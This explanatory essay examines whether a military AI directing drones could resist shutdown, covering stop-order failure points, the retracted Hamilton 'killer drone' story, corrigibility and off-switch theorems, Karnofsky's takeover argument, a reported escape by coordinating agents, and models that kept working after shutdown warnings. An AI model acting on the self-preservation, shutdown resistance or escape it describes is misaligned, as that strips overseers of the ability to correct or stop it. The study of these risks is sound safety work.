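# A Military AI That Resists Being Shut Down: Its Power Supply, Other Machines and the Means to Halt It

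## The scenario, and how a military system is switched off

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. In the military version, a highly capable AI directing armed robots continues after its operators order it to stop, keeps itself supplied with electricity and recruits other machines. This has not happened. The scenario began in fiction, and some researchers and military officers have since treated it as a security problem, partly because armed forces now field weapons that select their own targets. Whether it could happen depends on how an order travels from a person to a motor, who runs the power supply, and how many copies of a program exist and where they are.

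### A running case and its four conditions

Suppose an army runs a large AI model in a data centre two hundred kilometres behind a front line. Officers at a headquarters give the model general orders, such as to watch a river valley and stop armoured vehicles from crossing it. The model makes a plan and passes tasks to three lead nodes. A lead node is a system that turns a general order into specific orders for the machines under it. In this scenario, each one is a computer in a truck that commands twenty drones and five ground robots by radio. A second data centre holds a copy of the model, ready to take over if a missile hits the first.

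On the fourth day the officers notice drones searching a village well outside the valley. The cause might be a bad map, a badly worded order or something in the model itself. They decide to halt everything while they find out. They are the operator, the person or unit with authority to direct a system and stop it, so they send a stop order. The machines would land or stand still in an exercise, but in this scenario they don't, because the model shows shutdown resistance, meaning it prevents, delays or ignores its own shutdown.

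For the drones to still be flying a month later, four conditions must hold. The model must control physical systems. It must have a reason to resist, such as a goal that a shutdown would keep it from achieving. It must survive without human maintainers, who keep the power station running, replace failed servers and charge the drones. And it must be able to control more machines, because seventy-five vehicles would soon crash or wear out. The first two conditions are enough for an hour of resistance, but the other two matter more with each day that passes.

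Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American institute RAND, drew up a similar list in 2025 for a much larger catastrophe. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberately heating the climate. Vermeer's Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists the four things such an AI would need, which only partly match the running case.

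| Running case | Nearest RAND requirement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control of physical systems | Control of the key systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | The army hands over the drones at the start; RAND's AI has to gain its systems |
| A reason to resist | An objective to cause extinction | Resisting a shutdown takes no wish to harm anyone |
| Survival without human maintainers | The ability to carry on without humans | Much the same, over a shorter period |
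| Reach over further machines | The ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide its actions | The help comes from machines, though human helpers would serve too |

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements they identified would fail to cause extinction, but thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. The scenario considered here requires less. In its summary of the RAND report, The Sociable argued that AI could cause considerable devastation, well short of extinction, if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it decision-making powers. An army that deploys a model to direct other machines has already given it that access and those powers.

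*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects that RAND set the AI too tight a schedule. It argues that once humans have lost control they will probably not get it back, so the AI has no need to hurry. That holds for an AI that can maintain itself, but one that still depends on human technicians has only until essential equipment, such as a cooling pump, breaks down and nobody repairs it. The third condition therefore does most to determine whether a loss of control is temporary or lasting.

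### The path of a stop order

A stop order passes through several people and machines before it takes effect. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed what might make such a weapon fail. The list, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduced it, includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Each of these can block a stop order at some point along the way. Only the cyber attack involves an enemy, and none involves an AI with aims of its own.

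The path begins with a decision, which requires someone to notice the drones over the village and have the authority to stop them. If headquarters sees the battle only through the model's summaries, and those summaries leave out the village, nobody there will notice. A duty officer at three in the morning may not know who is allowed to halt three lead nodes in the middle of an engagement. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time an AI requests human approval for a strike, the software has already positioned forces, ranked targets and narrowed what the human can choose. A late stop order has the same weakness, because earlier decisions have already determined where the drones are.

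The receiving machine must then authenticate the order by checking that it comes from its operator. Otherwise, any enemy with a transmitter could stop the whole fleet. These checks normally use cryptographic keys, which expire, and a truck that had its radio replaced last week may still hold the old set. It would then reject a genuine stop order as a forgery, because it is designed to discard any order that fails the check. Looser checks would let through more genuine orders, but also more false ones.

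The order then has to travel over two communications links, one from headquarters to the lead node and one from the lead node to each vehicle. Hills, distance, a broken antenna or jamming can cut either. A drone that loses its link follows its lost-link behaviour, the response its makers programmed for that event, and many makers now program it to continue. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives two examples. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives on its target, could go on pursuing a target after losing the data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the quadcopters could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. This design is sensible against an enemy who jams radios, but it means a drone can continue its mission when a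 stop order sent after the link fails cannot reach it.

If the order does arrive, it goes to the onboard controller, the small computer that turns instructions into motor commands. The controller may have frozen, or its software may queue the stop order behind other work. A programmer may also have defined "stop" as "end the current task", so the drone begins the next one. Even if the drone stops, a routine instruction sent a second later by a program on the lead node that has not received the stop order can set it moving again.

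The motors and the power come last. A ground robot can brake and stand still, but a quadcopter falls if its motors are turned off, so "stop" has to mean landing or flying home. That takes some minutes, during which it keeps flying under the same software the operators have just decided not to trust. A relay can also stick and leave a motor running, and stopping the motors does not make a warhead safe.

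All of these look the same from headquarters, because in each case the order has gone out and the drone is still flying. In the first minutes, the officers could not tell whether the AI was resisting or a key had expired, and an expired key is much more likely.

### One vehicle, the directing model, every copy

The target of a shutdown order matters as much as how the officers transmit it. Stopping one vehicle leaves seventy-four others operating, and the lead node may even send another drone to fill the gap, since covering gaps is one of its functions.

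Stopping the directing model is easier in one respect. The army knows which building it runs in, and technicians can end the program or cut power to the servers without using a radio. But the vehicles do not stop with it. Each lead node still holds its last general order, which includes the village, and keeps turning it into specific orders until the task is complete or the truck runs out of fuel.

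Stopping every copy is a different task, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers that any suitable computer can run. In the running example, the second data centre takes over when the first stops responding, as it should after a missile strike. An automatic failover cannot distinguish a strike from a deliberate shutdown unless someone has designed it to. There may also be backups, a test version at a training base and the supplier's own original. All of these copies can exist without the AI having "escaped". To stop them all, the army needs a complete list of their locations and authority over every one, including any that belong to a company.

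### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually describe a person's role by its relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a strike and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it finds and attacks targets after launch without human involvement. Just Security roughly matches the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" to a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" to a human on it. The Pentagon defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Annett and Giordano, in Breaking Defense, add a human "near the loop", whose involvement changes with circumstances.

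The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these categories are based on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. They don't show whether a stop order would reach the weapon. A drone that chooses and attacks targets without an operator may still have a working radio and turn back on command, while one whose operator approved its only target may lose contact a second later and fly on.

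The categories also describe how people use a system as much as how it is built. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described operators who made the final call on every strike. A change of orders might be enough to move the drone from one category to another.

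The running case fits the scheme badly because the directing model never fires a weapon. Officers could be in the loop for every strike, approving each one, while the model decided where the drones flew and which targets reached the officers' screens. According to Just Security, AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, have no clear place in the Pentagon's categories. The U.S. Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this leaves the question open too. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting.

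Annett and Giordano propose writing the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and priorities that hold throughout the operation. These keep working when the radio fails, but officers who change their minds after that cannot update them.

### Where the idea comes from

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and they hold both governments to ransom. The plot contains most of the scenario considered here, which reached military journals later. In an essay for the Army War College's War Room in about 2017, Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel, argued that superintelligent AI belonged in national strategy. He expected a private company, not an arms programme, to develop it. He thought any sentient system would inherently protect itself, and that it would "probably be best not to try and unplug it".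 Sullivan assumes a lot, above all that such a machine would be sentient and would get past any barrier humans set up.

*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) considered the largest-scale version of this scenario, in which an AI becomes a singleton. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority over a whole civilisation. Zweibelson pointed out that such an AI would directly control every security force, including nuclear weapons, and complained that military debate about AI rarely went beyond the next tactical tool. He thought such a system was decades, if not centuries, away.

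In the same year, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a story that many people now take for a real event. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* retells the story in full.

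No such test took place, even in simulation. The Society added a note to its conference report, and PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes the note at length. In it, Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* added the same correction beneath its headline. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had conducted any such simulation, in a statement that Task & Purpose printed.

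The story is therefore not evidence of how any AI behaves, but it is a better illustration than its reputation suggests, because its second half describes a real design problem. Penalizing the drone for attacking its operator leaves the rest of its scoring unchanged, so the operator's orders still reduce its score. This is a small instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

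### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Weapons have been able to choose their own targets since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself. According to Just Security, the Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Onboard AI can now also recognise trucks, fuel tanks and people, and constant jamming in the war in Ukraine has given both sides a reason to use weapons that work without a radio link.

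The earliest reported deaths date from 2024, and the claim rests largely on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that they had no video feed or other link after launch, and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. Nobody watched the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human-piloted drones inspected the area later, and that the Ukrainians used what they found to put the result at "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

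In a second case, on 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck and concluded that AI had made the final choice of target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which drew on *The New York Times*. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reports that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that a commercial Nvidia computer on board selected the object to hit. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop, Ruberry wrote in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

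The investigators belong to one side of the war, but their account does not read like propaganda about killer robots. As *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes their account, the operators had chosen a category of target, propane tanks at a petrol station, and the deaths came from bad flying. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming cuts a drone off, only what people entered before launch still counts for legal liability, and the same is true of control.

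The United States appears to be more cautious in practice than in its written policy. Just Security reads current policy as authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons and knows of no report that the US military has deployed any, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. That policy is under revision. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The senator's letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026) warned against shortening tests or limiting the judgement of commanders and operators.

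The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would gather the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. International law is moving more slowly. A United Nations conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled, Løvold (2026) reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

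These examples are still some way from the running case. The drone at Zaporizhzhia controlled only its own airframe, for one flight, and needed no maintainers because it was not meant to return. Nobody could have recalled it, but only because its builders chose to fly it without a link to an operator. Command software is closer to the running case. Anduril's Lattice platform already coordinates groups of drones, much as a lead node would, under a single human operator. In the war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps that come before and after a weapon is aimed. None of these accounts describes a general-purpose model that runs the whole arrangement without humans.

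The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large panel of experts, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarises the report as saying that AI would first have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. The report predates the models of late 2026, which plan over much longer tasks. A military AI would also already have access to real-world systems, because the army would have connected it to them.

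## The view that a capable system would resist, and could succeed

An ability to resist shutdown matters only if the system has a reason to use it. In his War Room essay, Patrick Sullivan attributed that reason to sentience. The researchers who take the scenario most seriously don't assume sentience. They argue that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to stay in operation, that designers have no dependable way to remove this reason, and that a system capable or numerous enough could then win. Some of these claims are theorems, which hold for every agent that meets their conditions. Others are assumptions about how engineers will build real systems, and the claim that the AI could win is a forecast.

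### A goal that shutdown would frustrate

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-preservation, that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom generalised the point into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which he thought held for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

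Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into steps before criticising it. Suppose an army orders a ground robot to hold a bridge until a relief column arrives. The premise is that, for many goals and situations, an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it preserves itself. This is true of the robot, which can't hold the bridge without power. The first inference is that such agents will probably try to preserve themselves. That follows only if the robot chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal and knows that an operator can switch it off. The second inference is that the robot will probably avoid shutdown, which follows only if no other goal, including obedience, outweighs holding the bridge. The premise is close to common sense, but both inferences rest on assumptions about how engineers will build the robot.

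A system could resist being shut down without fearing death, because it can't complete its task once it is off. The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats it.

Suppose holding the bridge is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0. The chance that a stop order comes before the relief column is 0.2, and blocking the order subtracts 0.05, perhaps for the time and battery charge it uses. If the robot complies with stop orders, it finishes the job only when none comes, so its expected value is 0.8. Blocking lets it finish every time, for a value of 1 minus 0.05, or 0.95. A robot that picks the option with the higher value will therefore block the order, because doing so gains it 0.15.

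It would keep blocking as long as the penalty for doing so stayed below 0.2, the chance of losing the job. Blocking is still worthwhile if it works only 30% of the time, since it yields 0.81, provided that a failed attempt brings no further loss. This result arises because the designer left out of the score both the value of obeying an order and the harm the officers wanted to prevent by sending it.

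*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) extends the calculation to an agent that earns a reward at every step for as long as it runs. Each step carries some chance of shutdown, and the agent values the next step's reward at a fixed fraction of this one's, called the discount factor. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that complies can expect about 50 steps' worth of reward. An agent that removes the threat at the outset can expect 99, minus any reward it gives up to do so. Resisting is therefore the better choice if the agent gives up less than about 49 steps' worth. A more impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, does better by complying, since the same formulas give 9.2 for complying and at most 9 for resisting.

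These formulas are exact for the model, but the model assumes that resistance always succeeds and that its cost is fixed. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that this cost would be much higher while a machine still depended on human industry for complex parts.

Holding a bridge is a convenient example because staying in operation is nearly the whole task. Some mathematics supports the claim that other goals also favour staying in operation. Saklakov builds on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, who proved that in a broad class of idealised decision problems, most possible reward functions favour policies that avoid shutdown, because shutdown cuts off later options. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that a rational agent with randomly drawn desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires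 as they are. But engineers do not draw goals at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most value functions is poor evidence of what a particular agent will do. Applying the theorem to a military AI requires assuming that training produces something like a typical goal from the set of possible goals.

### Putting a price on shutdown

The obvious fix is to reword the order as "hold the bridge until relieved or told to stop." Someone then has to choose the score the robot gets for stopping, in addition to the one it gets for holding the bridge.

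*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out requirements for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or provoke them. The agent must tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, it must repair the measure or at least report the fault. It must also keep its programmers able to correct and stop it as it changes, so any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

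In a model by Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score depends on its ordinary task. If somebody does, it gets a fixed payoff for shutting down. Suppose the agent can change the chance of a press by taking an action that lowers its task score. They proved that the agent will act to make a press less likely if the payoff is below a certain level, and to make one more likely if the payoff is above another level.

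The bridge robot can illustrate both theorems. As before, the chance of a stop order is 0.2, and blocking it lowers the robot's payoff by 0.05. Suppose the robot can also guarantee that the order comes, which lowers its payoff by the same amount. The engineers set the payoff for shutdown at 1, the full value of the mission, and then the mission's value changes.

| Value of the mission | Leave the order alone | Block it | Provoke it | What the robot does |
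|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as planned | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Leaves the order alone |
| 2, after an unexpected opportunity | 1.80 | 1.95 | 0.95 | Blocks it |
| 0.5, after a setback | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Provokes it |

At the planned value, any payoff between 0.75 and about 1.06 would have worked. If the system loses only 0.01 by interfering, the range shrinks to between 0.95 and about 1.01. Soares and colleagues also note that the less a system loses by manipulation, the closer the payoff must be to the value of carrying on. More capable systems would presumably lose less by interfering, so engineers would have a smaller margin for error with the systems where they need it most.

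For an army, a robot that provokes its own shutdown may be worse than one that blocks it. Soares and colleagues warn that a robot that aims to be shut down but cannot press the button itself might do harm on purpose to persuade its operators to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless defends building systems whose goal is to shut down. Such a system will press its own off-button if it has access to it. If it worked out how to escape control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone, so the design also works as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson consider the manipulation problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Their case is strongest for a program that can reach its own switch, and armies may be reluctant to give every drone a way to switch itself off in battle.

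A shutdown payoff that rose and fell with the value of the mission would avoid both failures. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) described a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Such an AI has reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the detonation. Soares and colleagues worked out a version in which a correction term keeps the shutdown payoff equal to what the agent expects from carrying on. They proved that such an agent will not give up anything to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

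They also proved that it will give up nothing to keep its own creations stoppable. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make those machines halt on command, because the correction term compensates it for any loss in the shutdown case. The directing model behind the river valley would be in much the same position if it wrote software for its lead nodes. *Human Control* (2023) addresses this by defining a system as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too, and by treating the decision to obey as a separate event from the shutdown itself.

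Indifference can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it stays on only when the coin lands heads. The correction term then credits it with 10 in every case, so it builds the arm. On a battlefield, such an agent would have reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever the fighting went badly.

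Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their demands. In the legal study *The Law of Stop* (October 2026), Perez writes that engineers have since made real progress on resistance, but that the literature has "stopped short of a robust solution".

### What Thornley proved

The results so far concern agents that maximise a numerical score, and a real AI may not work that way. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement makes the first two difficult to meet.

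His First Theorem concerns an agent with three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else that happens afterwards. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the opposite will reliably try to cause it. In plain terms, the conditions are these:

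- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It does not mind when probability shifts between prospects that it values equally.
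- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

Most of these conditions describe any minimally sensible planner. The theorem would be no cause for concern if useful agents usually had no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem makes that unlikely. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proved that if such an agent has no preference between two prospects, it cannot prefer a third prospect to only one of them.

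His example of an agent that discovers facts illustrates the consequence. A run can be short, because shutdown comes early, or long, and either kind can yield from zero to five facts, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts among runs of equal length, it can be neutral about at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, and so has a reason to interfere with the button. An agent with less orderly preferences would not fit this pattern so neatly, but the more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the less it can be neutral about the button.

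Under the Third Theorem, an agent willing to give up a smaller gain now for a larger one later will, in some cases, also give something up now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and more patient agents will give up more. Thornley supposes that the fact-finder would rather have 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If an extra step with no discoveries makes no difference to it, it will sacrifice the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. The theorem again assumes complete and consistent preferences, and also that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step. Patience is hard to do without, since an agent that cared only about the next few seconds could not hold a bridge for a week.

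Thornley has two doubts about the obvious solution, which is to drop the last of the six conditions and train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. A developer who punishes an agent for physically blocking the button may produce a general aversion to interference, or only an aversion to the methods that came up in training, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which. The drone in Hamilton's story, for example, had learned only to spare its operator. The aversion may also be too weak. It could hold in every test and then fail when the agent meets an opportunity larger than any it saw in training. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer a design that never gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

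The theorems are sound, but whether they apply to military AI depends on whether real systems meet their conditions. Thornley treats the conditions as possible ways to avoid the problem. On first inspection, he found none that an engineer could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and easy to stop. He has explored completeness further. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also pursues incomplete preferences and combines them with the field's other main idea, making the agent unsure of its own goal.

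### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled that idea as a game between a human and a robot. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot on the bridge is deciding whether to blow it up. It estimates a 0.6 chance that demolition would help its side, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that a friendly column still needs to cross, in which case demolition is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for an officer who never makes mistakes, the officer allows the demolition only when it helps, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

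If the officer decides wrongly 30% of the time, a good demolition goes ahead in only 70% of cases, which contributes 4.2, and a bad one goes ahead in 30%, which subtracts 2.4. Waiting is then worth 1.8, still the best choice. But a robot certain that the demolition is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 7 by waiting, because the officer would only add a 30% chance of stopping something good.

| Robot's choice | Unsure, officer never errs | Unsure, officer errs 30% of the time | Certain of +10, officer errs 30% of the time |
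|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 6 | 1.8 | 7 |

In general, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is provably never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The robot lets the human switch it off because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal. It therefore has the same motive for keeping the switch working as it has for doing the job.

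The bridge robot has more reason to ask the officer when it is less sure of its plan, and less reason when the officer errs more often. If the officer errs 30% of the time, the robot stops asking once it is more than about 82% sure that the demolition would help. If the officer errs only 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any set of beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

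These conditions are hard to meet in a wartime headquarters. The officers in the running case may be tired, and they may depend on the model's own summaries. A model that estimated their error rate from their record might arrive at a high figure, which within the game is a reason to bypass them. Better information for the officers would therefore improve their decisions and also strengthen the model's reason to wait for them.

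Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The robot's incentive to wait also disappears as it becomes sure of what the human wants. Their game has only one round, and the human's decision is the only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

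This argument assumes, though the theorem cannot prove, that engineers know how to build a machine that aims to benefit its operator and is uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues had already described a machine that is uncertain and learns from people, yet still resists being stopped. Told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it drugs them to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to make it stop.

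### Whether it could win

In the traditional argument, an AI that resisted shutdown would succeed because it is the better strategist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players. Bostrom describes a system with "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, persuasion, weapons research and, above all, planning. An AI that planned better than its opponents would behave well until it could win, rather than make an attempt that they could detect and stop.

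This makes the forecast hard to test, because good behaviour during trials fits both a harmless system and one waiting for a chance to resist. The comparison with Go also somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Both Go players see the whole board and neither runs out of stones, whereas a model in a war has to rely on inaccurate maps and drones that break. The value of better planning under those conditions is a matter of judgement.

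In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity even without superior intelligence. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes an AI with roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains it already has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

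He takes his figures from a simplified reading of a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he assumes that the AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second, so the computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on it.

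The division is correct, but both inputs are forecasts. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would still be about three million copies, roughly as many as there are people in the American forces and their reserves. The conclusion that humans would lose depends less on the exact count than on Karnofsky's other premise, that the copies share an aim and act together. He says he assumes this for the sake of argument, and he leaves why they would do so for later essays.

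Copies of an AI system can evidently organise themselves without a human plan. Perez recounts a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and set up their own message board, though nobody had told them to cooperate. They broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program grading their test, which is very different from a shared aim of overpowering people. Hugging Face also detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from.

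Karnofsky agrees that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to secure some place to run, probably with the help of people they had persuaded, paid or threatened. He thinks companies and governments would by then be using AI throughout the economy, possibly including in robots and weapons. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. Keeping the number of AIs small would not reassure him either. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because the AIs would be surrounded by spare computing power.

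He also does not trust rival AIs to keep one another in check. If they are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. In a war, the enemy's systems would have to join forces with those of the army they are fighting, as the two computers do in *Colossus*. That is a much stronger assumption than cooperation among copies of one model.

The army in the running case has two data centres, which might run far fewer copies of the model than the hardware that trained it could. Its AI would have the numbers Karnofsky describes only if copies elsewhere joined in. Otherwise it would have to rely on better planning and on the drones and robots the army had already put under its command, for as long as those had electricity and working parts.

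## Two rival views: the switch would work, or commanders are the weak point

The theorems and Karnofsky's headcount both describe a conflict between a machine with reason to stay on and people who want it off. Some critics expect capable systems to stop when it matters, or institutions to keep the power to stop them. Others think the switch will work but officers won't use it, because the army can no longer fight without the machine. Both groups could be right, since officers might never order an obedient machine to shut down.

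### From some resistance to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad narrows the problem before testing it. He keeps Thornley's requirement that an agent be useful and not resist shutdown, but considers only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. This excludes a system that merely causes a nuisance by ignoring a stop order while sorting invoices. He argues that warnings about extinction depend on this narrower problem being hard, because otherwise people could turn off the dangerous system in time.

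Instrumental convergence gives less support to the narrow version. A real system may have many goals, and a catastrophe would ruin some of them. The robot holds the bridge so that a relief column can cross, and if a catastrophe killed the column, holding the bridge would serve no purpose. Anyone who concludes that the robot would resist even then must assume that it does not value human welfare for its own sake, or that its other goals often outweigh a disaster. Thorstad calls these strong premises and points out that they do not follow from the general claim about self-preservation.

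The argument from experiments has three steps. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too. Therefore, some future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad expects few people to contest the first two steps but rejects the third. His main example is an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three of thirteen models usually kept working on maths problems after a warning that the next request would shut them down.

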